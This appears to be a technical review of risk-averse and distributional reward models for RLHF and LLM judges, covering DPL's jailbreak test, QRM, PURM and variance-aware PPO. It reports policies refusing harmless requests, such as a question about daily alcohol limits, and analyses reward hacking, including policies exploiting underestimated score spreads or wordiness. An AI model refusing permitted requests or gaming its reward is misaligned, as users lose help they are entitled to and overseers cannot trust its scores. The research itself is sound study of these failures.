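A language model that rates answers assigns a probability to every possible score. Developers usually keep only the score it writes down, which is the most probable one, or mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the mode with other ways of turning the distribution into one number and found that using the mean identified the better answer more often than using the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

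It also tested two cautious ways to summarize the distribution, the 0.01-quantile, following DPL, and the risk-averse mean. The risk-averse mean is the mean minus a version of the standard deviation that counts only scores below the mean. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench for judges that rated each answer on its own without first writing an explanation.

| Reading | GPT-4o, 9 levels | GPT-4o, 99 levels | Llama-3.1-8B, 9 levels | Llama-3.1-8B, 99 levels |
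| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | 84.0 | 81.7 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Median | 84.6 | 85.2 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| 0.01-quantile | 84.3 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 86.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4 | 86.7 | 79.9 | 79.7 |

On ordinary comparisons with a nine-level scale, the 0.01-quantile is up to 3.7 points less accurate than the mean, largely because it often gives both answers the same score. With 99 levels, there are fewer ties and the gap is less than a point. The risk-averse mean is at most 0.6 points more accurate than the plain mean, which is too little to show that risk aversion itself helps.

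Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring reduces the spread of its scores. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments didn't train any policy on these scores.

Later studies support the mean over the mode. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) measured how often a judge's ratings contradicted its own direct comparisons. Using the mean on a finer scale and a better way of breaking ties in comparisons reduced the contradiction rate from 23.3% to 14.9% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions several times and combined the resulting scores. On three datasets, the average score correlated with human scores at 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common score. Keeping only cases where more than half of the rewordings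 agreed raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but a training reward can't skip the other, more difficult cases. Filling in the average for those cases gave 0.51 to 0.61, which was worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets.

Developers who use several judges can combine the judges' distributions before reducing them to one number. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) does this for six small judges, giving each a weight that depends on the example. Across 16 test conditions, the combined judges' rank correlation with human scores was on average 0.039 higher than that of the best single judge.

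Their method multiplies the judges' probabilities together, which suits accuracy but works against caution. Suppose one judge gives a 50% chance to a rating of 1 and a 50% chance to a 5, while another gives 0.1% to the 1 and 99.9% to the 5. Multiplying with equal weights gives a 3% chance of a 1, while simple averaging gives 25%. The 0.1-quantile is therefore 5 with multiplication and 1 with averaging, so combining the judges' ratings can hide the risk of a low rating before any cautious formula is applied.

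### Whose judgement does a low quantile follow?

Suppose 99% of annotators rate a completion 5 and 1% rate it 1, and the reward model predicts this exactly.

| Score | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | 4.96 |
| Entropic risk measure, $\lambda = 1$ | 4.57 |
| Entropic risk measure, $\lambda = 3$ | 2.53 |
| 0.01-quantile | 1 |

If the reward is the 0.01-quantile of the distribution, low scores from one annotator in a hundred can give a completion a low reward. Those scores barely change the mean. With the entropic measure, their effect depends on how many annotators give them and how low they are.

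A veto for 1% of raters can protect people, for example if those raters are pharmacists who notice that the answer recommends a lethal dose. It can also teach the policy to leave a religious minority out of its answers to everyone, if those raters object to any friendly mention of that minority. The quantile is the same in both cases. Using it also makes tactical rating much more effective, because an organised 1% can veto any answer but can lower the mean on a five-point scale by at most 0.04.

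Even when a minority has a great deal at stake, a low quantile may work against it. In the college admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, suppose again that mentioning the Pell Grant costs each high-income student 1 point and gains each low-income student 10. What the 0.01-quantile recommends depends on where the low-income students' zero lies:

| Zero for low-income students | Mention: high-income, low-income | Omit: high-income, low-income | 0.01-quantile: mention, omit |
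| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An answer without the grant | −1, 10 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| An answer with the grant | −1, 0 | 0, −10 | −1, −10 |

If these students count information about the grant as a bonus, the quantile favours leaving it out, because mentioning it mildly annoys the majority. If they count its absence as a loss, the quantile favours mentioning it. The stakes are the same in both rows, and the mean favours mentioning the grant in both.

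Comparisons can't show which row is right, because every student makes the same choice in both. Ratings help only if the two groups use the scale the same way. A developer who uses a low quantile to protect minorities therefore relies on a zero point that the data may not determine.

The result also depends on how the distribution is represented. A normal distribution fitted to the 99–1 split has a 0.01-quantile of 4.03, so the 1% have no veto. For the opening example's 80–20 split, the normal 0.01-quantile is about 0.5, which is lower than anyone's rating. With QRM, a group would have to supply about 5% of the ratings to control the lowest quantile. Even where 1% of the ratings can decide the result, they may be careless labels rather than different opinions.

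In data that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the competing groups are the two criteria, and using a low quantile means that a low score on either can rule out an answer. Suppose a harmful answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −1 and 1. With equal numbers of each label, the harmful answer has the higher mean (0.5 against 0), but the refusal has the higher 0.01-quantile (−1 against −3). If the refusal had scored −4 for helpfulness, the harmful answer would have the higher quantile too. The 0.01-quantile that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested on jailbreak prompts therefore favours refusals only when the harmful answers have the lower worst score.

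## Does scoring by a lower quantile stop jailbroken completions from winning?

In the 2023 experiment that first tested this, scoring by a lower quantile roughly halved the number of jailbroken completions that won. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on 187 pairs of completions, each with one safe and one jailbroken answer to the same prompt. An ordinary scalar model scored the jailbroken answer higher in 47 pairs. The categorical version of DPL, scored by its 0.01-quantile, did so in 25.

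### What the experiment measured

The prompts came from a 2023 collection by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt and were designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, often by making the helpful answer harmful. The collection includes answers from ChatGPT and Claude, labeled by whether the chatbot behaved well. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the prompts that exactly one chatbot had handled safely.

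The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the jailbroken completion higher. A model that always scored refusals higher would do well on this measure, so the researchers also report helpfulness accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the response annotators preferred in HH's helpfulness test set. All the reward models are fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B. "Combined" in the table means the mixture of both criteria in which GPT-3.5 relabelled half the data.

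| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 98 | 72.6% |
| Scalar | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 7 | 49.5% |
| Scalar | Combined | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, mean | Combined | 30.5% | 57 | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, 0.01-quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 38 | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | Combined | 32.1% | 60 | 66.2% |
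| Categorical DPL, 0.01-quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 25 | 66.2% |

Training with distributions didn't help by itself. The mean scores from both versions of DPL favored jailbroken completions more often than the scalar model's scores did. The whole improvement came from switching to the lower quantile, which reduced the number of jailbroken wins by 19 for the normal version and by 35 for the categorical one.

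Both quantile scores are about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the combined scalar model. The quantile caused that loss in the normal version but not in the categorical version, where accuracy was 66.2% with or without it.

Simply relying more on the harmlessness labels would lower helpfulness accuracy by more than two points. A developer could instead choose a scalar model at random for each prompt, using the combined one 45% of the time and the harmlessness-only one 55% of the time. The expected jailbreak rate would also be about 13%, but helpfulness accuracy would be only about 58%.

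### Could the difference be luck?

With 187 pairs, the scalar model's 25.1% has a standard error of 3.2 points, and the categorical quantile's 13.4% has one of 2.5. Because both models scored the same pairs, the uncertainty in the difference depends on how many pairs they ranked differently, which the researchers don't report. In the least favourable case, no jailbroken completion won under both models. They would then have ranked 72 pairs differently, and the difference of 22 pairs would be 2.6 standard errors from zero. Luck in the choice of pairs is therefore unlikely to explain the categorical result.

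The normal version's result is much weaker. It preferred nine fewer jailbroken completions than the scalar model, a difference of 1 to 3 standard errors, depending on the overlap.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent and ignore differences between training runs. If several prompts present the same request in different ways, the true error is larger. The chatbots' styles may also confound the results, because the safe answer in each pair came from one company's chatbot and the jailbroken answer from the other's. If one chatbot gave the jailbroken answer much more often, a reward model that scored its style lower would get a low jailbreak rate without detecting any harm.

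### When a quantile changes the winner

In the normal version, a completion's 0.01-quantile is its mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Write $m_J$ and $s_J$ for the mean and standard deviation of the jailbroken completion, and $m_S$ and $s_S$ for those of the safe one. The safe completion wins exactly when

$$m_J - m_S < 2.33\,(s_J - s_S).$$

Suppose the jailbroken completion's mean reward is 1 higher than the safe completion's, and the safe completion's standard deviation is 1. The safe completion then wins only if the jailbroken one has a standard deviation above 1.43. If the standard deviations are equal, the jailbroken completion wins at every quantile level. If the safe completion has the larger standard deviation, a lower quantile penalizes it more, so a jailbroken completion can win even with a lower mean.

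Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate one pair in which scoring by a lower quantile works as intended. The jailbroken completion has the higher mean, but its distribution is so much wider that its 0.01-quantile is lower. The fall from 57 to 38 means that at least 19 pairs switched to favouring the safe completion, though others may have switched the other way. The researchers don't report the typical spread for each kind of completion, so it isn't clear how often the safe one had the narrower distribution.

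### Refusals are disputed too

There is no obvious reason why a refusal's scores should be less spread out than a harmful answer's. A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, so annotators using different criteria should disagree about it too. Suppose half the labels are for helpfulness and half are for harmlessness. If a harmful answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores −2 and 2, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the quantile can't separate them.

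The method works best when the safe completion is only mildly unhelpful:

| Completion | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbroken answer | 5 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mild refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flat refusal | −4 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The jailbroken answer has the highest mean. A low quantile ranks it below the mild refusal but above the flat one.

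The safe completions in this experiment seem to have lost little helpfulness compared with the jailbroken ones and gained a lot of harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the jailbreaks to jailbroken completions being generally more helpful, but the model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the jailbroken completion higher in 98 of 187 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. The harmlessness model scored the safe completion higher in 180 pairs.

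This may be partly due to the staged labels. The HH prompts meant to provoke harmful responses mostly had harmlessness labels, so GPT-3.5 supplied most of their helpfulness labels. If GPT-3.5 rated refusals leniently, its labels made refusals look less disputed than they would be among people who wanted an answer.

People disagree about refusals. Zhang and colleagues used one of their distributional reward models to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They averaged the predicted divisiveness of five language models' answers to each prompt and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse. The quantile depends on how wide each answer's distribution is, and the averages don't show whether the refusals or the compliant answers had the wider ones. In MultiPref, differences between two refusals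 contributed to 20% of the disagreements, so annotators can be divided even when neither completion complies.

Zhang and colleagues also found that where people disagreed about complying or refusing, an AI judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. This counts somewhat against the idea that GPT-3.5 was lenient towards refusals, although the instructions were different. A reward model trained on AI labels may therefore learn that refusals usually lose, rather than that people are divided about them.

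### What the worst 1% means on ten levels

The categorical version has the best result, but its score is harder to interpret. Any completion with at least 1% of its probability on the bottom level has a 0.01-quantile of 0, so all such completions tie.

The entropy bonus in DPL's training makes this more likely because it rewards putting a little probability on every level, so the 1% that determines the score could come from the bonus even if no annotator disliked the completion.

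Ties would also make the result look better than it is. The jailbreak rate counts only pairs in which the jailbroken completion scores higher, so a tie counts as a success even though it gives a policy no reason to prefer the safe answer.

Spreading each level's probability evenly over an interval avoids ties. Suppose the score is the 0.01-quantile, and the reward model puts 2% on the bottom level for the safe completion and 5% for the jailbroken one. By the usual definition of a quantile, both score 0. With intervals, the safe completion scores halfway through the bottom interval and the jailbroken one a fifth of the way through, so the safe completion wins. The score then mostly measures how much probability the reward model puts on the bottom level.

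Siththaranjan and colleagues don't specify which calculation they used. Poddar, Wan and colleagues adapted the released DPL code for *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, but their instructions cover only training the two versions and don't mention a quantile. Ties lowered the accuracy of AI judges on a nine-level scale, whereas categorical DPL's accuracy stayed at 66.2%, which hints that either ties were rare or Siththaranjan and colleagues used something like the interval method.

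### Later uses of the same test

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) ran the jailbreak test on a different kind of distribution. Its method, POPL, learns a set of reward functions that share the same fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and differ only in their final layer.

To choose a reward function, POPL shuffles the training comparisons and goes through them in order. At each comparison, it discards the candidates that rank the pair wrongly, unless all of them do, and it stops when one candidate is left. It repeats this with new shuffles to fill the set, then makes small random changes to the survivors to produce the next round of candidates. When two comparisons conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle takes priority, so some survivors follow the helpfulness labels and others follow the harmlessness labels.

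The researchers scored each completion by its mean reward across the set and by its 10th-percentile reward. They compared POPL with Bayesian REx, which samples reward functions according to how well they fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Method and score | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POPL, mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
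| Bayesian REx, mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| Bayesian REx, 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |

POPL's mean already does better than normal DPL's quantile, and using POPL's percentile instead improves the result by only about five pairs. Much of the benefit is therefore available without a cautious score. With Bayesian REx, the percentile changed the count by about one pair and reduced helpfulness accuracy to the level of guessing. The spread in that method reflects uncertainty about a single reward function, and penalizing that uncertainty gave almost no protection against jailbreaks.

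Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues list the same DPL figures as the original paper, to the decimal, so their table isn't an independent replication of DPL.

*Hummer* (2024) applies the same measure to scalar reward models. One that used Llama-2-7B and the HH data had a jailbreak rate of 46.2%, compared with 25.1% for the combined scalar model in the DPL experiment. This 21-point gap between two scalar models is larger than the 12-point gap between the DPL experiment's scalar model and categorical DPL's quantile. The relabelling may explain some of the difference, but the jailbreak rate clearly depends heavily on the data and training. Further training on HH's harmlessness comparisons lowered the rate by 22.5 points, about twice the improvement from the quantile, though from a higher starting point.

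The evidence from newer models is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained the normal-distribution version of DPL on Llama-3-8B, using every annotator's label. It identified the preferred completion only 53.3% of the time on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels. Their own version, which reached 66.4% and 68.4%, also predicts a mean and a variance, but it uses ties and strength of preference and allows the two completions' scores to be correlated.

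It is hard to tell whether DPL's loss or its training was at fault, because the same loss gave 68.4% on HH in 2023. Fang and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Frick in which normal reward models performed about as well as Bradley–Terry ones.

No published study appears to have repeated the quantile test on a newer model. The prompts are also old; each one worked on either ChatGPT or Claude in 2023. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the reward models only to rank finished answers. They didn't train a policy on the quantile, so they didn't test whether that would produce a language model that resists jailbreaks.

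### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

In the DPL experiment, the models trained on one criterion had the best results. A developer who could use the harmlessness model on every jailbreak prompt and the helpfulness model on every ordinary one would get a jailbreak rate of 3.7% and helpfulness accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 13.4% and 66.2% for DPL's best quantile score. In practice, the developer would sometimes choose the wrong model, because many jailbreak prompts disguise what they ask for.

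Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train separate models and combine them, but point out that this requires a record of which criterion each label used. They had such a record but didn't report a combined score, so the experiment doesn't show how DPL compares with this alternative. DPL has a clearer advantage when nobody can record the context, for example when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

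Developers can often ask annotators for both judgements, as Dai and colleagues did in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes and extends. Annotators compare completions once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness labels train a reward model $r$, and the harmlessness labels train a cost model $c$, which outputs higher numbers for more harmful completions. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective with $r$ as the score, subject to a limit on the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$.

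Developers set the limit $\tau$ on harm directly, but with DPL's quantile, the helpfulness needed to outweigh a given harm depends on the predicted spreads. The quantile also treats an unhelpful answer as a bad outcome, whereas the cost measures only harm.

A limit on average cost can allow a few very harmful completions. If 99 completions have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore compares the policy's cost distribution with the reference model's, and aims to make the policy no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* keeps the limit on average cost but adds a statistical guarantee that the policy meets it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances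 reward against cost during generation, without changing the language model.

These methods give each completion a single cost, so they can't represent disagreement among annotators about whether it is harmful. A distributional cost model could, and using a high quantile of its output would make the scoring cautious about harm without also penalising an answer that some people find unhelpful.

### Refusals of harmless requests

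Scoring by a lower quantile can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The helpfulness test in the DPL experiment is a poor check for this, because most of its prompts are ordinary requests. Suppose a full answer to the frozen-process question has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because people objected to similar wording in the reward model's training data, while a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The answer's 0.01-quantile is about −1.5 and the refusal's is about −1.2, so the refusal wins under the same ranking condition that blocks jailbroken completions.

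A low jailbreak rate doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between their rates of refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Refusals of harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones. These figures describe finished language models, so testing the lower quantile would require pairs with an answer and a refusal to the same harmless prompt.

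*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tackles the problem with separate signals. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a scalar reward model's score, which encourages helpful answers, and a score from GPT-5-mini, which discourages refusals. The method requires knowing which training prompts are harmless, whereas DPL is meant to work without that kind of context.

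## What happens to a policy trained on a risk-averse score?

Researchers have trained only a few policies on risk-averse scores. In the first experiment, from 2024, the risk-averse policy scored better at the low quantiles, but the researchers measured this with the same reward model they had used to train it. Later policies, trained with a penalty for uncertain scores, won more comparisons when an outside AI model judged them. Those judges compared overall quality, and nobody counted how many completions people would find harmful or offensive.

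### QRM's two policies

Dorka trained two policies that differed only in their reward. One used the mean of QRM's distribution, and the other used its exponential utility, which gives extra weight to low scores. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Dorka had fine-tuned on the preferred completions in HH.

The training prompts also came from HH, and the algorithm was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO samples several completions for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. Dorka sampled two per prompt, so training made the higher-scoring completion in each pair more likely.

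By the end of training, the cautious policy had higher 0.05- to 0.25-quantiles than the other policy and a similar mean. Dorka concludes that the cautious policy writes fewer responses that people would consider very poor, without getting worse overall.

All of these figures come from QRM, and no human or independent model checked them. Training on the utility directly rewards raising the low quantiles, so their rise mainly shows that the training worked. Suppose QRM wrongly predicts that nobody dislikes an answer that opens with a disclaimer. The cautious policy would learn to open with disclaimers and its low quantiles would rise, but readers would be no happier. The finding that the means were similar also depends on QRM's predictions being accurate.

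Dorka also trained only one policy on each reward, so it's hard to tell how much the curves would differ between two runs with the same reward. The paper doesn't give the value of $\lambda$, so we don't know how risk-averse the score was.

### Why higher quantiles don't mean fewer bad completions

Even if QRM's predictions were perfect, higher quantiles wouldn't show that the policy writes fewer terrible completions, because each curve summarises many completions, presumably as an average. For example, if 100 completions each have a 0.05-quantile of 0.40, and training raises 99 of them to 0.45 but lowers the last one to 0, the average rises to about 0.446 even though one completion is now much worse.

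Averaging the scores of the policy's worst completions, as Liu and colleagues do with scalar rewards, would come closer to what Dorka wants to know. But the reward model would still have to give low scores to terrible completions. QRM may not, because it averages scores across attributes, so a helpful but unsafe answer can get a middling score with no spread.

Rare failures are also hard to train away. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that RLHF generally samples completions from the policy itself, so low-reward ones may seldom appear. If a policy gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 completions, that answer appears in about one of every ten batches of 1,000. A cautious utility increases the penalty when the answer appears but doesn't make it appear more often. The paper's method samples low-reward completions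 more frequently.

### How the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model works

In March 2025 Sun and colleagues trained policies with the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) and used a different model as the judge. PURM gives each completion a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. It predicts a comparison by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over the possible scores:

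$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(m_1 - m_2,\; s_1^2 + s_2^2\big).$$

In the normal version of DPL, the completion with the higher sampled score always wins. PURM uses the logistic function to turn the gap between the sampled scores into a win probability, so the completion with the lower score can still win. If the first completion's mean score is 1 higher than the second's and both standard deviations are 1, DPL predicts that the first completion wins 76% of the time and PURM predicts about 68%. The logistic function also fixes the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary in DPL.

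PURM's training widens and narrows the distributions as DPL's does, but PURM estimates the average from random draws because the average has no simple formula.

The unusual part is how PURM measures uncertainty. Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation, because they argue that a wide distribution can still be certain if it lies far from all the others. Instead they use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

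$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m_1 - m_2)^2}{4(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}\right).$$

The overlap between two distributions is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. A completion's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with the completions the policy wrote earlier in training, using at most the latest million. The policy's reward is $m - \lambda u$, with $\lambda = 10$ in the main experiment.

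### What the overlap penalty rewards

To see what this penalty does, suppose every earlier completion has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the reward for four new completions.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Overlap | Reward after the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.77 | −7.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

The second completion has the widest distribution, yet it gets a smaller penalty than the first. The last completion scores four points worse than all the earlier ones and still gets more reward than a typical completion. In real training the earlier scores would vary, which would weaken these effects but not remove them.

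The third completion is the most worrying for reward hacking. A hacked completion often has an unusually high score, like the wordy answer in the UARM paper. Such a score overlaps little with the others, so PURM treats it as certain. A score far from the others makes the ranking clear, but the score can still be wrong.

To test the overlap measure, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. Average overlap rose as the share approached 50%, then fell as the reversed preference became the majority and the model learned it. They also found more overlap on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on ordinary chat. The two other methods they tested, one of them an ensemble, didn't show either pattern clearly.

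Both results fit a simpler explanation, that overlap is high when the model can't distinguish between completions. Overlap would also be high if the completions in the dataset were equally good, even if the model scored them accurately.

### PURM's results against scalar models and ensembles

Sun and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. The prompts came from HH. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained policy's answers to test prompts with GPT-4o's, in random order. Each ensemble below consists of five Bradley–Terry models.

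| Reward model | Highest win rate against GPT-4o | Training steps to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 14.6% | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM's best win rate was 5.6 points above that of the ordinary reward model, and its win rate began to decline later. Two other reward models designed to be robust peaked at 40.7% and 49.2%. The ensembles also delayed the decline, but subtracting their variance from their mean raised the win rate by only 0.8 points over using the mean alone. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that the members of an ensemble can share the same failures.

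The gain seems to come from the penalty rather than the new likelihood, because PURM with $\lambda = 0$ performed about as well as the Bradley–Terry model. With $\lambda = 50$, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Penalising overlap worked better than penalising the standard deviation or training on random draws from the distribution, which is evidence for the overlap measure despite its odd incentives.

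The comparison somewhat favours PURM, because Sun and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ for it but kept the weight on the ensemble's variance penalty from an earlier paper. They also report each method's highest win rate on the test prompts, so these figures partly reflect luck in the choice of checkpoint.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another reason for caution. It rated a 3-billion-parameter model's responses above GPT-4o's more often than not, which is surprising. Its instructions were to value conciseness but not to mark down long responses. Reward hacking often makes responses long-winded, so this judge could miss some of what the experiment was meant to detect.

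### Mild penalties on variance

Lou and colleagues also used an outside judge, GPT-4, to evaluate policies trained with URM. During training, they penalised any response whose total variance across the rated attributes exceeded a threshold. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and judged each pair in both orders.

Without a penalty, the PPO policy won 60.2% of comparisons. It won more with thresholds of 10, 30 and 50, and did best with 50, the mildest of these. The researchers suggest that stricter thresholds left too few responses to learn from. PURM's failure at $\lambda = 50$ fits this pattern, since some caution helped in both experiments but adding more made the results worse.

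Another experiment used iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new completions, the reward model picks the better one of each pair, and the policy trains on those choices. When training used every pair, the policy did badly and could end up worse than it started. When training used only the half of the pairs with the lowest uncertainty, the policy did better than one trained with the reward model recommended for that starting model.

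Unlike a penalty, filtering doesn't push the policy away from disputed completions. If the starting model already writes answers that a fifth of readers find dangerous, removing the pairs that contain them does nothing directly to stop it.

### Eighty policies for each method

Most of these experiments trained one policy for each setting. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-aware version in each of seven settings. Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each completion by the variance of its score and leaves the score itself unchanged. The penalty for making a completion more likely than it was in the reference model is therefore larger when its score is uncertain.

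They measured how often a trained policy's average reward ended up below the reference model's:

| Policy | Source of rewards | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO | Difference in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% | 2.3 |
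| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% | 0.7 |

The last column follows from the percentages and the 80 policies per method. Banerjee and colleagues report all seven differences as statistically significant, but three are smaller than one standard error, so chance could easily explain them. The other four are convincing. The two methods had nearly the same average reward in every setting.

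Only the GPT-2 setting had a separate judge, a larger reward model based on Llama 3. In the other six settings, a language model estimated the range of scores a diverse population would give a text for beauty, on a scale of 1 to 100. Training used a random score from that range, and the evaluation used the midpoint of a range from the same language model, so it has the same circularity as the QRM experiment.

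The differences in those six settings were also tiny. With Mistral-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ordinary policies averaged 33.09 points with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the variance-aware policies averaged 33.06 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. So variance-aware training made the outcome of a training run more predictable, but only by a fraction of a point on a 100-point scale. The experiment doesn't show whether any policy wrote fewer completions that people would hate.

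### A policy can exploit the spread too

A policy trained on a scalar reward model can exploit errors in the predicted reward. If the score is risk-averse, the policy can also exploit errors in the predicted spread by finding completions whose spread the model underestimates.

Suppose the score is the 0.01-quantile of a normal distribution. The policy can choose among 100 equally good completions, and the reward model's estimates of their standard deviations have a typical error of 0.2. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.5 too low. This error adds about 1.2 points (2.33 × 0.5) to the completion's score, although the completion is no less divisive than the others.

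The errors may also grow during training, as the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model learned from. In an experiment on summaries, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the reward model became less accurate on a policy's completions as the policy moved further from its reference model. At the same distance, the paper's method kept the reward model more accurate than an ordinary algorithm did. A KL penalty controls only the distance, so it may not be enough to keep the reward model accurate. The experiment measured how well the reward model ranked completions, and nobody seems to have tracked the accuracy of a predicted spread in the same way.

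There is some evidence that predicted spread grows on unfamiliar text. Sun and colleagues saw this with overlap, and Lou and colleagues found much larger variances on arithmetic, their example of unfamiliar data. But nobody had optimised those texts to have a low predicted spread. Training a policy on a cautious score favours unfamiliar completions whose predicted spread is wrongly low. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes recalibrating its intervals during training for this reason, but leaves broader policy tests to future work.

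### Looking uncontroversial, and being bland

A policy trained on a risk-averse score might learn to look uncontroversial. Suppose a direct answer to a question about euthanasia has a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a vague survey of opinions has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 0.01-quantiles are about −0.5 and 0.8, so the vague answer scores higher. Some developers would want that result. It would be worse if the reward model had only learned to associate a neutral tone with agreement among readers. The policy could then give the same one-sided answer in a neutral tone and get a narrow predicted spread, even though readers disagreed as much as before.

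None of these policy experiments compared the predicted spread in ratings with the actual spread. Doing so would require several people to rate the completions from before and after training. If the predicted spread shrinks and the actual spread doesn't, the policy has learned to produce completions that the reward model predicts people will agree on, but that they still rate differently.

There is also little evidence about blandness. In the PURM experiment, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to consider whether a response was natural and engaging, and PURM's policy won the most comparisons, which counts against severe blandness. But one of its winning answers, to a user who asked how to get free clothes, opens with remarks about sustainability and ethics and tells the user to take stock of their wardrobe before mentioning thrift stores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repetitive,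 wordy and stylistically exaggerated text as typical results of reward hacking, and this answer has some of these traits.

### Refusals under the ordinary reward model

The little evidence on refusals favours risk-averse scoring. Sun and colleagues show two harmless questions that the policy trained on the Bradley–Terry model refused to answer, one about free clothes and the other about how much alcohol a person can drink per day. It replied that the alcohol question violated "fundamental principles of personal responsibility". The policy trained on PURM gave typical daily limits and named a few health risks.

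A scalar score can therefore cause excessive refusals by itself if refusals score well. Penalising uncertain scores may help when the reward model is unsure about those refusals. But these are two hand-picked examples, and the researchers don't report how often either policy refused.

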